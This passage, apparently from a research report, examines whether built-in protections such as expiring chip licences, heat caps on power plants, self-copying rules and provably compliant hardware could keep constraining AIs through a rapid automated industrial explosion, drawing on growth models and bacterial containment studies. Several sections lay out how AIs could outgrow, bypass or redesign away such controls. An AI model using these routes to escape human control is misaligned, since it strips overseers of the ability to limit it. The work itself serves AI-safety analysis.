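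A keyholder could also use the shutdown power for private or political gain. In December 2023, security researchers investigating why some Polish trains wouldn't start reported finding code that locked the trains after they had been in competitors' repair workshops. The manufacturer, Newag, denied putting it there. With heat caps, a government that controlled another country's licences could threaten to shut down that country's power plants. Petrie leaves open who would authorise chips, but mentions domestic regulators and countries in an international agreement.

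One answer is to require several keyholders to agree, but this makes some kinds of abuse easier. If a renewal needs five signatures out of seven, a thief must obtain five keys to forge it. But any three keyholders could make every licence lapse by refusing to sign, and could threaten to do so unless their demands were met. Requiring four signatures instead would raise the number of refusals needed to four, but a thief would then need only four keys.

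Keyholders may also keep renewing licences that they should let lapse, because they fear a recession, depend on taxes from the plants, or rely on advice from the AIs they are supposed to restrain. Choosing keyholders from countries with different interests would help, unless they all depended on the same advisers. Ordinary industry pressure is already considerable. Texas regulators dropped a non-refundable fee and extended deadlines before adopting their connection standards in September 2026 (DiGangi 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). The changes left SB 6's power to cut off data centres in place, but they show that officials can change the terms of access quickly.

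Officials can still stop large data centres before they join a grid, if they are willing to. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* explains that in August 2026 Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking grid connections, and ERCOT paused approvals to switch on those of 75 megawatts or more. The queue held requests for more than 474 gigawatts, about five times the highest demand the Texas grid had ever met. As of late November, there was no public sign that the pause had ended.

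In other states, officials are still deciding who may choose what to cut off. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, wanted large new users to secure extra power or risk being cut off first in an emergency. FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* reports that federal regulators rejected this part of PJM's plan and left the choice to the states. Pennsylvania's utility commission has proposed a similar rule, according to CBS News' *Pennsylvania Utility Commission one step closer to increasing consumer protections*. A worldwide heat cap would need agreement among authorities that have much less in common than these do.

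Connecting many plants to one shutdown system also gives attackers a valuable target. In December 2015, intruders took control of systems at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and remotely opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers for several hours. In *Who Controls the Off Switch?* (2010), security researchers Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria warned that electricity meters with remote off-switches could allow an attack on a whole country.

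For chips, Petrie recommends using different keys for different batches, so that one theft wouldn't unlock them all. Keyholders also need backups, because an attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable the chips. Another defence is to limit how many plants can stop in a day. A limit of 1% would give people time to notice an attack, but a legitimate shutdown would take 100 days. An economy that doubled every year could grow by about 21% in that time.

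### What the switch can still reach

SB 6 lets Texas cut off a data centre's grid electricity, but that doesn't necessarily stop its computers. In some emergencies, the law explicitly allows a data centre to use its own generators instead of reducing its demand. A data centre that never connects to the grid can't be cut off this way. Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026) says facilities with no grid connection would generally fall outside ERCOT's connection process, though they may still have to register with the state.

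An expiring licence inside each chip would reach further, because it would work wherever the chip got its power. But it would become ineffective once AIs could replace those chips with unlicensed ones, as would a heat cap's tripwire once AIs had power plants without it.

Suppose AIs use 1,000 gigawatts and draw only 100 of them from a grid that people can shut down. If people depend on that grid for all their electricity, shutting it down completely would leave them with none while reducing the AIs' power by only a tenth. Cutting off only the AIs would avoid most of that harm but still leave the AIs with 900 gigawatts. If data centres on the grid had taken over the operation of water systems and hospitals, people would have good reason to exempt those data centres too.

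## How fast could AIs replace the equipment that carries the protections?

How long legacy equipment would remain a large part of the economy depends on how fast the economy doubles. The most detailed estimates come from Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving.

### How fast could machines make more machines?

A company that builds a second factory today has to find people to work in it. If robots and AIs did all the work, factories could produce their own workers too, and growth would depend on how fast equipment could make more equipment. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates this speed from US government input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. It combines these with figures on how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly the equipment wears out.

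In this model, an industry's output can supply other industries, replace worn-out equipment or add new equipment. If every industry grows at the same rate g, then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. For each dollar of output, A gives the materials and services that production uses up, D the equipment that needs replacing, and B the equipment that must be in place. Binder solves for the mix of industries with the highest g.

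As a made-up example, suppose each dollar of an industry's yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials, wears out 5 cents of equipment and requires 75 cents of equipment in total. That leaves 45 cents for new equipment, so g is 0.45/0.75, or 0.6 a year, and the industry doubles in about 14 months.

The real tables give a similar answer. Binder starts with free labour and adds complications one at a time.

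| Added to the model | Doubling time, plants running day and night with normal downtime | Doubling time, no downtime at all |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| Construction delays | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| Some output consumed | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

Robots slow growth only slightly because they cost little compared with the work they do. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of people earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. In the third row, mining and energy need twice as much equipment, since the best ores run out and fossil fuels would need replacing. In the fourth, delays average a month for machines and six months for buildings.

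Consumption has the largest effect on the doubling time, making it nearly twice as long, because people would use some of the output for homes, food and travel. Binder thinks competition could shorten it again. If two equal countries could both grow this fast, but one reinvested all its output and the other reinvested half, the first would be producing about twice as much as the second after two years.

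### Why the first doubling takes longer

Today's economy produces too little machinery and construction for rapid growth. Machinery makes up about 1% of US output, but it would make up 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Construction would rise from 5% to nearly 20%.

Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the change from one economy to the other, starting when AIs and robots can do all the work. In the model, living standards never fall below today's. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, but electricity and other utilities take much longer because they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of equipment to expand. If the economy reinvests half its output and new equipment takes half a year to build, utilities take 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again.

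Scrapping old buildings and machines for parts would save a few months at most, because people still use most of them and much of the rest is housing. A fast-growing economy would therefore have little reason to dismantle its old power plants. It could leave them running, with their protections intact, and outgrow them.

Rapid growth could also start from a small investment. In a simplified version of the model, the economy doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of its output into automated production, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1%. A small group of investors who ignored a rule on protections could therefore overtake everyone who obeyed it.

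### Better methods and a ten-day solar panel

These estimates assume that factories keep their present methods, which their designers chose when labour was expensive. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers what would change if labour were cheap. Factories would no longer need offices, and trucks would no longer need cabs. Manufacturers could also return to older methods that used more workers and less machinery, such as those of a 1947 steel mill. Binder estimates that these changes would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months without any new technology.

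Energy would then be among the main limits on growth, so Binder also designed a solar power system to reproduce itself as fast as possible. Its panels are plastic sheets about a tenth of a millimetre thick, with two light-absorbing layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that manufacturers can deposit as very thin films. Robots would unroll the sheets on the ground and staple them down.

A square metre of this panel takes about 4.1 megajoules of energy to make. It delivers 40 watts on average, or 3.5 megajoules a day, so it produces the energy used to make it in about 1.2 days. Cables, voltage converters and batteries take much more energy to make, so a complete system that stores power overnight and sends it 1,000 kilometres needs about ten days.

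The factories that make the panels, batteries and cables also take energy and time to build. Binder includes them and finds that energy production could double no faster than once every ten days to a month, depending on the design and how long materials spend in transit.

This is a limit for energy production alone, and it depends on several untested assumptions. Robot labour must be abundant, companies must mass-produce this kind of double-layer perovskite panel, which they do not yet make at scale, and the proposed battery catalyst must last a year, although laboratories have tested it for only hundreds of hours. Binder also relied on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to estimate how light many of the factories could be. The design would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at about 100 terawatts, a few doublings above today's energy use. Iodine could come from seawater, but the panels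 would probably need a recipe without caesium.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached similar conclusions a year earlier with rougher methods. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), they describe three stages:

1. AIs direct human workers. Better workers, better-run firms and more people in manual jobs together raise physical output about tenfold. The forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests this could happen within a few years.
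2. Robots replace the workers, and factories build more robots and factories without human help.
3. Machines that work at the scale of atoms build almost anything, and copy themselves in days or weeks.

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar note that US manufacturing produces about half as much value each year as its equipment is worth, which suggests a doubling time of two years. They expect AI management to cut this to about one year, but they also conclude in the same note that the first doublings would probably take "a few years". The third-stage estimate relies on a comparison with animals. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, which shows that complex organisms can multiply quickly, but neither animal makes turbines or chips.

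In their model, unlike Binder's basic one, growth speeds up. They expect robots to become cheaper as factories make more of them, so the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings of the robot stock. If the first three doublings take a year each and the growth rate then doubles, six doublings take four and a half years instead of six.

Davidson and Hadshar also estimate Earth's "carrying capacity" for robots, which could be far above its capacity for people. If robots used 5% of the sunlight that reaches the planet, there could be 100 trillion of them, each using as much power as a human body, for a total of 10,000 terawatts. If that power came from nuclear plants or fuel instead, Balbi and Lingam's equation gives about 6 degrees of warming.

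### Where automation stands

No economy could copy its own equipment in 2026. Binder wrote in August that AI systems were not close to doing all the cognitive work people do, and that his own attempts to automate his job had failed. Robots with ordinary cameras and simple grippers could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Language models could operate robot arms and fly drones.

Some robot hardware was already fairly cheap. The Chinese company Unitree sold a child-sized humanoid robot for about $13,500, and Tesla was reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-sized Optimus. Binder argues that robots are limited by control rather than hardware, since industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century.

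But according to Davidson and Hadshar, manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by May 2025, and the world's stock of all robots had taken six years to double. Binder's model requires more than 20 million robots about four years after full automation. He compares this with the research group Epoch AI's estimate that factories might make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030, but only if demand rose very sharply.

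### Could chips or people slow it down?

Commenters on Binder's series suspected that chips would limit growth. Factories for the most advanced chips are extremely complex, their equipment takes a long time to make, and extra money might not speed this up much. A silicon wafer spends about 90 days in production. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips would be a small part of the equipment a growing economy needs, and that manufacturers could make up for long lead times by expanding production further. He added that he had not studied the question in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside one of the model's broader industries.

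This dispute matters more for protections in AI chips than for those in power plants. If the supply of advanced chips doubled only every two years, six doublings would take twelve years, and locks inside existing chips would stay important for longer. A furnace or generator can run on much simpler electronics, which more companies know how to make.

Other machines might cause similar delays. Vehicles and robots contain thousands of parts from long supply chains, which Binder concedes could limit growth more than energy does. His tables include the cost of these parts but can't show whether a new factory would get them all on time.

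A more basic objection is that full automation may never arrive. The economists Jones and Tonetti describe production as a chain with "weak links", in which the tasks that improve slowly hold back total output. If machines could do everything except repair other machines, for example, a shortage of repairers would limit the whole economy.

Binder answers that people freed from other jobs could do the remaining ones. If people were still needed for one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of workers. This assumes most people could learn those tasks, which may be untrue if the tasks need rare skills. But if production did grow 20-fold, legacy equipment would make up at most 5% of the economy by the time the shortage began.

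Binder's calculations also don't estimate how likely an industrial explosion is. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the analysis shows an explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. Binder partly agrees, writing in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that economists who expect slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

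Growth could also stop because people had enough. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. An economy that stopped growing at ten times today's output would use about 190 terawatts, far below the level at which waste heat becomes dangerous. But by then legacy equipment would make up at most a tenth of the total, so a protection against later growth would have lost most of its coverage.

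### How much equipment would still have protections?

Suppose that at some point people lose the ability to require protections. Every machine already in use has a perfect one, and no later machine has any. After n doublings, legacy equipment makes up at most

1/2ⁿ

of the total. The share is lower if some of it has worn out.

Energy use has to double about six times from today's level to add heat equal to 1% of what Earth absorbs from the Sun. If people lose control at the start, legacy equipment makes up at most 1/64 of the total, or 1.6%, after those six doublings. If they can still require protections for the first three doublings, the legacy share is an eighth, and if they can do so for the first five, the share is half.

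The table converts six doublings into calendar time.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Six doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Present methods, starting from today's mix of industries, half of output reinvested | 4.3 years, then 2.3, then about 2 | 13–16 years |
| Present methods, some output consumed | 1.2–2.2 years | 7–13 years |
| Present methods, everything reinvested | 0.7–1.2 years | 4–7 years |
| Robot factories that speed up after three doublings | 1 year, then 6 months | 4.5 years |
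| Methods redesigned for cheap labour | 4–8 months | 2–4 years |
| Limit for the fast solar design | 10 days to a month | 2–6 months |

The first row is the most realistic for an economy that has just automated. The other rows start from an economy that has already rebuilt its industry for growth, and the last row covers only energy production. All the rows assume the whole world's energy use grows together. If a single country with a sixth of the world's energy use automated, it would need two or three more doublings to reach the same total by itself.

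Six doublings is a less exact guide for solar power because it usually adds less heat than nuclear or fossil power. An electric economy also needs less energy for the same work, because electric motors waste much less than engines. Binder assumes one unit of electricity replaces three of fuel. Land would probably run out first, after about five doublings, when legacy equipment would make up at most 3% of the total.

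If the economy kept burning fossil fuels, carbon dioxide would become dangerous much earlier than waste heat. Binder estimates that oil could support roughly one doubling of the world's buildings and equipment, but coal could support many more. After one or two doublings, legacy equipment could still be a quarter to a half of the total, so limits built into it would affect emissions more than they would later affect waste heat.

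### Why durable equipment offers little protection

One response would be to build protections into equipment that lasts a very long time, but rapid growth makes such equipment a poor investment.

Suppose a durable machine costs $100 and lasts 25 years, while a cheaper one does the same work for $40 but lasts only five. With interest at 5%, the durable machine costs about $7 a year and the cheaper one about $9. If money invested elsewhere doubled every year, the durable machine would cost about $69 a year and the cheaper one $29. Most of the durable machine's life would come after the economy had grown thousands or millions of times larger, when the machine's output would hardly matter.

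Binder therefore designed his panels to last one year, compared with the 25 years typical of today's solar farms. If the system doubled every 16 days, it would double more than 20 times before the first panels wore out.

Making a seal or a sealed processor last longer would change little, because even if legacy equipment never wore out, its share of all equipment would halve each time the total doubled. The return to older manufacturing methods could also make protections easier to leave out. Many machines from 1947 had no computer control, so modern copies might work without any processor that could carry a limit.

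### What growth cannot replace

A growing economy can't build a second atmosphere, more land or new ore deposits, so these stay important however often the machines around them change.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* reports that almost all platinum-group metals come from three deposits, in South Africa, Russia and Zimbabwe. Copper is more widespread, but the copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. In an economy ten times as large, mining a tonne of copper would take about 3.3 times as much equipment.

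People who controlled the right mines could make growth more expensive, but they probably couldn't stop it. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and there are often alternatives to the equipment that now needs platinum-group metals. Binder estimates that declining ore quality would lower the growth rate of the economy he models from 0.79 a year to about 0.77.

The atmosphere would still carry the gases from every factory, old or new. But AIs could replace the stations that measure those gases, and the gates and locks at a mine, as quickly as any other equipment.

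## Can a protection be copied into everything built later?

Legacy equipment with protections becomes a smaller share of the economy as new equipment is built without them. Coverage would not shrink if the machines that build other machines also built in the protections. A chip plant could make only controllers that enforce a heat cap, and machine tools could make parts only for equipment that uses those controllers. The new equipment would include more chip plants and machine tools with the same restrictions. After six doublings, the whole economy would still have heat caps, rather than only 1/64 of it. Nobody appears to have designed such a system for heavy industry, but programmers and biologists have both built features that survive copying.

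### How a tool could pass on a rule

In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how a hidden change to a compiler can be copied into later versions. A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run, and programmers use old compilers to produce new ones. Thompson described a compiler altered to recognise two programs. It added a secret password to the program that checks logins, and both alterations to any new version of the compiler. Thompson could then delete the alterations from the written code, and every compiler made with the altered one would still have them.

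This works only while everyone uses descendants of the altered compiler. A programmer with an independently written compiler can translate the same code and get a clean version. A self-copying heat cap would have the same weakness, and it would also have to cover physical parts.

A machine tool would have to recognise what it was making. Many colour copiers can block the copying of banknotes because central banks print a special pattern on the notes. A steel shaft has no such pattern, and the same shaft fits a turbine with or without a heat cap. The rule would be easier to apply to a component that many machines need and few plants can make, such as a controller chip. A chip plant could refuse any design that the keyholders had not signed. But a turbine can run with a much simpler chip or without one.

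The new machine would then need a working copy of the rule, including the instruction to copy it again. Copying the software is the easy part, because a factory can compare each copy's digital fingerprint with the original's. The factory also has to install an accurate sensor, seal the enclosure and connect the controller to the shutoff valve, without which the software cannot stop the machine.

To help enforce export controls, several manufacturers already fit advanced machine tools with sensors that lock the machine if someone moves it. The owner must then ask the manufacturer to unlock it. This limits where the tool works, which is much easier to detect than what its products are for.

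An unprotected line of machines could begin with any old tool that lacks the rule. A lathe can make most of the parts of another lathe, and in the 1980s the American hobbyist Dave Gingery published instructions for building a small foundry, a lathe and other machine tools largely from scrap metal. Advanced chips would be much harder to make this way. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print their finest patterns, so an unprotected line would first have to reproduce a very long supply chain.

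Exemptions are another possible starting point. Repair shops need spare parts that don't come with a new controller, and laboratories need to test prototypes. Inventors could also build something the rule's definitions don't cover. A rule written for power plants might not apply to a plastic solar sheet that a robot staples to the ground.

### Limits built into bacteria

Biologists have the best measurements of how long built-in limits last in things that reproduce. They want to use engineered bacteria to treat disease or clean up pollution without the bacteria spreading. Some bacteria double in less than an hour, so researchers can follow them for many generations and count the cells that escape the limits. The usual benchmark comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which considers fewer than one escapee per 100 million cells (10⁻⁸) acceptably safe. A litre of dense culture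 holds about a trillion cells, so it could contain almost 10,000 escapees and still meet the benchmark.

One approach is a kill switch. *'Deadman' and 'Passcode' microbial kill switches for bacterial containment* (Chan, Lee and colleagues, 2015) describes two for the gut bacterium *E. coli*. In the "Deadman" switch, two genes suppress each other, and the engineers made one much stronger. A chemical in the culture blocks the stronger gene's effect. When the chemical runs out, the stronger gene shuts off the weaker one, and the cell makes a toxin and an enzyme that destroys one of its essential proteins. The "Passcode" switch keeps the cell alive only if it detects the right combination of chemicals.

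James Collins, who led the work, told MIT News in *“Kill switches” shut down engineered bacteria* that engineers can put these circuits into many organisms without changing much of the genome. That makes the circuits convenient, but it also means that a cell can lose them without much harm.

The other approach is to make the cell depend on something it can't find in nature. Mandell, Lajoie and colleagues (2015), in *Biocontainment of genetically modified organisms by synthetic protein design*, used software to search 13,564 positions inside 112 essential *E. coli* proteins for places where a synthetic amino acid called bipA would fit. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and bipA is larger than any that cells normally use. The team redesigned essential enzymes so that without bipA the enzymes don't fold properly and the cell stops growing.

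For comparison, the team also tested bacteria that depended on DAP, a natural ingredient of bacterial cell walls. About nine in a billion escaped within a week, which meets the NIH benchmark. But when the researchers added the remains of dead bacteria to the culture, the DAP-dependent cells got enough DAP from them to multiply. The bipA-dependent cells couldn't multiply, because dead bacteria contain no bipA.

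Lee and Chan, in *Next generation biocontainment systems for engineered organisms* (2018), put the escape rates of kill switches and similar gene circuits between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸. *An engineered bacterium auxotrophic for an unnatural amino acid* (2015) describes bacteria that needed a synthetic amino acid only to make the antidote to a toxin they carried. One escapee appeared for every 71,000 cell divisions, so needing a synthetic nutrient was not enough by itself to contain them.

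| Safeguard | Measured escape rate | Escapees to expect in a trillion cells |
|---|---|---|
| Toxin whose antidote needs a synthetic amino acid | 1.4 per 100,000 cell divisions | Roughly 14 million |
| Kill switches and similar gene circuits | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 1 million |
| Dependence on DAP, after 7 days | 9 × 10⁻⁹ | 9,000 |
| Dependence on bipA in several enzymes, after 14 days | None found; detection limit 2.2 × 10⁻¹² | A few at most |

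The last row is based on about 450 billion cells, none of which escaped. In *Synthetic auxotrophy remains stable after continuous evolution* (2021), Kunjapur, Napolitano and colleagues tested one of these strains for much longer. They grew three populations in parallel for about 100 days and reduced the supply of bipA from 100 micromolar to nearly 0.1. This should have favoured any cell that could live without bipA, but the researchers found none, even when they grew litre-sized cultures to check. The bacteria did adapt to grow normally on a tenth of the bipA their ancestors needed, with mutations in genes involved in moving chemicals in and out of the cell. Each population lived in only a millilitre of liquid, though, so the experiment is only weak evidence against an escape that might occur once in many litres.

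### Why dependence outlasted kill switches

A random mutation can free a cell from a kill switch by breaking part of the switch. *E. coli* miscopies roughly one letter of DNA in five billion, so a toxin gene 1,000 letters long picks up a change about once in five million divisions, and many of those changes disable it. Pieces of DNA that jump around the genome can also land in the gene and break it. In a large population, some cells will have a broken switch before it is needed.

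These cells may also grow faster while the switch is supposed to be off, because toxins leak. *Prolonging genetic circuit stability through adaptive evolution of overlapping genes* (2023) discusses a toxin called RelE that mutations quickly inactivated, even in bacteria that were making its antidote. A heat cap with frequent false alarms would likewise give its owner an incentive to disable it, because it would cost the owner money even when the planet was far below the limit.

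By contrast, a cell has to make a badly folded enzyme work again to escape dependence on bipA. Few mutations do this, and they don't do it well. Escapees from one of Mandell and colleagues' strains took nearly six hours or more to double. When the researchers mixed such escapees with bacteria that had never needed bipA, at 100 escapees per normal cell, the normal bacteria took over within eight hours.

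In the first versions, a single change could rescue both redesigned enzymes. Some cells lost the system that destroys misfolded proteins, which let them keep using both enzymes even though they were defective. If each enzyme had needed a separate mutation, the bacteria should almost never have escaped. The team blocked this route by reducing the cell's ability to put ordinary amino acids where bipA belonged, and the 14-day tests found no escapees only after that fix. The researchers could let early versions fail, sequence the survivors and improve the design, but people may not get that chance with a protection for the whole planet.

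Designers of newer kill switches have made cells depend on the switch to survive. Kato and Mori (2024), in *Genetically stable kill-switch using “demon and angel” expression construct of essential genes*, used a gene that a cell needs in small amounts but that kills it in large amounts. They removed the cell's normal copy, so a cell that loses the switch also loses the gene it needs. The RelE researchers overlapped the toxin's gene with one the cell needs to make an amino acid, so some mutations that break the toxin also harm the cell.

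The Wyss Institute's *Kill switches for engineered microbes gone rogue* describes another approach, from Pamela Silver's group. One circuit kills cells that lose a genetic memory switch, and another makes a toxin in the cold. Both worked for at least 140 generations in the laboratory. In a ten-day test in mice, fewer than one in 100,000 cells escaped the cold-activated switch, but the NIH benchmark is much stricter.

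An engineer might copy this approach by making the controller that enforces a heat cap also control the turbine's speed, so that removing it would stop the turbine. But an engineer could then replace it with one that controls only the speed, changing many parts at once, testing the result on a computer and discarding the failures. A bacterium can't do that, because mutation changes its DNA at random and every intermediate version has to survive.

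The bipA strain with the most changes differed from its parent by only 49 letters in a genome of 4.6 million, so a laboratory with the right equipment could restore the original enzymes without much difficulty. Some of the bacteria regained them on their own when researchers mixed them with ordinary *E. coli* that could pass on DNA. Similarly, an old drawing of a turbine without a heat cap would let someone build the unprotected version.

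Deliberate omission is a greater danger than accidental copying errors, which should be a smaller problem for machines than for bacteria. Ten billion machines would be only a hundredth of the number of cells in a litre of bacterial culture. If a factory accidentally omitted the protection once in a trillion copies, the chance of this happening at least once among ten billion new machines would be about 1%.

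### How fast an escape grows

Suppose an unprotected line starts with a share u₀ of all industrial capacity. If its growth rate is higher than that of protected equipment by s a year, the time until it makes up half of the total is

t = ln[(1 − u₀)/u₀]/s

For a starting share of 0.1%, the logarithm is 6.9, so an advantage of 0.07 a year gives about 99 years and an advantage of 0.7 a year gives about 10 years.

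A protected economy that doubled every year would have a continuous growth rate of about 0.7. An advantage of 0.07 therefore means that the unprotected line grows about a tenth faster, perhaps because it saves the cost of sensors and inspections. The protection would be most vulnerable when people needed it, once the heat cap took effect. Protected equipment would then stop growing while the unprotected line kept doubling every year, which could give the unprotected line an advantage of 0.7.

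| Starting share | Years to reach half, advantage 0.07 | Years to reach half, advantage 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 197 | 20 |
| 1 in a billion | 296 | 30 |

Making the escape a thousand times smaller delays the result by only 99 or 10 years. Reducing the growth advantage of unprotected machines helps much more. If one in 1,000 new machines were built without the rule, but unprotected machines multiplied no faster than protected ones, 99.7% of equipment would still be protected after six doublings.

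The absolute size of the unprotected line matters more for the planet than its share. Suppose protected equipment stays at today's 19 terawatts and the unprotected line starts at 0.1% of that, or 19 gigawatts. If the unprotected line doubles every year, it matches the protected equipment after 10 years and passes 1,200 terawatts, the 1% mark for waste heat, about six years later.

People or protected machines could slow it by finding and closing unprotected plants. If they remove them at a rate r, the unprotected share shrinks whenever

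r > s

They would have to close about 7% of unprotected capacity a year if the advantage were 0.07, and about half if it were 0.7. They could also reduce the advantage by refusing to sell parts, power or materials to any plant without a valid certificate. A small unprotected line would then have to make everything itself, which would slow it at first. Once it could supply all its own needs, the boycott would make little difference.

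### Could machines depend on a habitable Earth?

The bacterial results suggest a different kind of protection, in which machines would stop working if Earth became unlivable for people. Some machines already depend weakly on livable conditions. Most data centres keep the air entering their servers below about 27 °C, many use fresh water for cooling, and engines need oxygen to burn fuel. Aircraft tyres contain a large share of natural rubber, which comes from a tropical tree.

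These dependences are too gradual to serve as limits. A gas turbine loses roughly half a percent to one percent of its power for each degree the air warms, so 6 degrees of warming would reduce its power by a few percent, and its owner would build a few more turbines to make up the loss. To copy the bacterial design, engineers would need something that failed completely, such as a chip that stopped working when the air outdoors stayed too hot for people.

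The owner could then keep the chip in a cooled room. A machine can respond only to conditions it senses, and it's much cheaper to keep one room habitable than a planet. *Engineered orthogonal and obligate bacterial commensalism mediated by a non-standard amino acid* demonstrates this kind of workaround with two strains of *E. coli*. One strain needs a synthetic amino acid and the other makes it from simple sugars and similar nutrients, so the dependent strain can live wherever the other one does. If machines needed natural rubber, AIs could likewise grow rubber trees in greenhouses while everything outside died.

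Growth could also remove the existing dependences even if no one tries to escape them. Binder's fast-growing economy runs mostly on electricity, which makes oxygen much less important. Data centres can cool their servers without using up fresh water. Full automation would end perhaps the most useful dependence today, which is that factories need human workers, who can't work for long in unbreathable air or deadly heat.

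Engineers could make redesign harder by spreading a dependence through many components, as Mandell and colleagues spread theirs across separate parts of the genome. This would delay a company with ordinary engineers. But AIs that could design turbines, chips and factories could also redesign those components, and they would need to do it only once, because every later machine could copy the new design. The dependence would then last only if the AIs chose not to remove it or someone was able to stop them.

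### Does selection defeat every control?

The writer Forrest Landry and the AI safety organiser Remmelt Ellen argue that even AIs that tried to preserve a protection would eventually fail. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a series of posts named after their theory, applies the argument to machine systems that are fully self-sufficient and last a long time. It concludes that nobody can build such a system that stays compatible with biological life, so the only safe choice is not to build it. The argument has five main premises:

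1. Machine parts wear out, so a self-sufficient system must keep making new ones.
2. The parts change over time, because the system learns new software, redesigns hardware and connects components in new ways.
3. Parts whose effects on their surroundings help produce more of the same parts become more common. This happens whether or not anyone intends it.
4. Machines and living things need different conditions. Computer hardware tolerates a much wider range of temperatures than people do, and making it requires heat and chemicals that would kill them. Selection therefore pushes the environment away from what people need.
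5. No control system can detect and correct enough of these effects to stop the process.

Landry estimates that the process would destroy the world's ecosystems in less than 500 years. That speed doesn't require a large advantage. By the formula above, if nothing removed it, a variant that began as one part in a billion would need an advantage of only 0.04 a year to make up half the total after 500 years.

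Critics mostly dispute the fifth premise. They point out that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, and that a more capable AI could add more checks and backups. Copying software accurately is especially easy. If a factory compares 256-bit fingerprints of the original and the copy, the chance that a random error goes unnoticed is about one in 10⁷⁷, which is too small to matter in any economy.

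Landry and Ellen accept that machines can copy bits reliably, but they worry about physical effects that the designers didn't think to measure. In a discussion of the theory, a defender gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX that lost a panel in flight in January 2024. Workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place, although Boeing and its regulator had tightened their controls after two earlier crashes. The theory's defenders add that error correction removes only the harmful variants it can detect and leaves the rest to spread.

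The Boeing example supports the claim that some errors will get past any control, which is weaker than the fifth premise. The theory requires errors to spread faster than anyone can find and correct them. After the panel blew out, American regulators grounded similar aircraft until airlines had inspected them, and most were flying again within weeks. In the terms used above, the premise requires s to exceed r in every self-sufficient machine system that anyone could build. A widely discussed summary of the argument states this premise without proving it, and nobody has measured either rate for such a system.

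Biology offers some evidence against such a general claim. A human body has about 30 trillion cells, and selection within the body favours any cell that divides faster than its neighbours. DNA repair, cell suicide and the immune system usually hold such cells back for decades, although about 40% of Americans eventually receive a cancer diagnosis. So control can withstand selection for a long time, but perhaps not indefinitely. Machines could have an advantage over bodies, because their controllers could study each failure and redesign the checks.

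The critics' reply also assumes that the controllers want to keep the protection. Error correction preserves whatever design its operators choose. If AIs chose a turbine design without a heat cap, the same fingerprint checks would prevent any factory from putting the cap back.

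## Can proof or physical law bind an AI more capable than its makers?

If AIs chose to remove a protection, it would have to withstand engineers more capable than its builders. Ordinary locks and seals are unlikely to do so, since Johnston's team defeated every seal it tested. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that mathematics can do better, because no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something physically impossible. If a machine acted only after checking a proof that the action was safe, greater intelligence wouldn't help an AI deceive it.

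### Code that carries its own proof

The argument depends on proofs being easier to check than to find. Finding a proof can take years, but a checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. Metamath, a public library of formal mathematics, has a checker only 300 lines long. People could therefore let an AI they distrust search for a proof, and would need to understand only the checker and the statement the AI claims to have proved.

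In the 1990s, the computer scientist George Necula used this difference to let computers safely run programs from strangers. In his method, *proof-carrying code*, the computer's owner publishes a rule, such as that a program may read only its own part of the memory. The program's author attaches a proof that the program obeys the rule, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. If someone alters the program in transit, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the rule.

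Tegmark and Omohundro would extend this to physical equipment. *Provably compliant hardware* can be proven to meet a formal specification. Examples are a lock that opens only for the correct key and a chip that runs only proof-carrying code. Secure circuits check each action against the specification before the device carries it out, and further rules restrict how anyone may change the specification. They would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move on to the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make them. They say compliance would not depend on fear of a court because breaking the rule would be physically impossible, which makes this the strongest form of embedded enforcement.

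They also argue that nothing weaker than proof is enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that if a computer can't be proved safe, there must be a way to make it unsafe, which a capable AI may find. In principle this is right for a machine with a finite number of states, because checking every state would count as a proof. But a controller with only 1,000 bits of memory has about 10³⁰¹ possible states, so a safe machine may have no proof short enough for anyone to find. Designers would have to keep their machines simple enough to verify, which is easier for a heat cap than for an AI.

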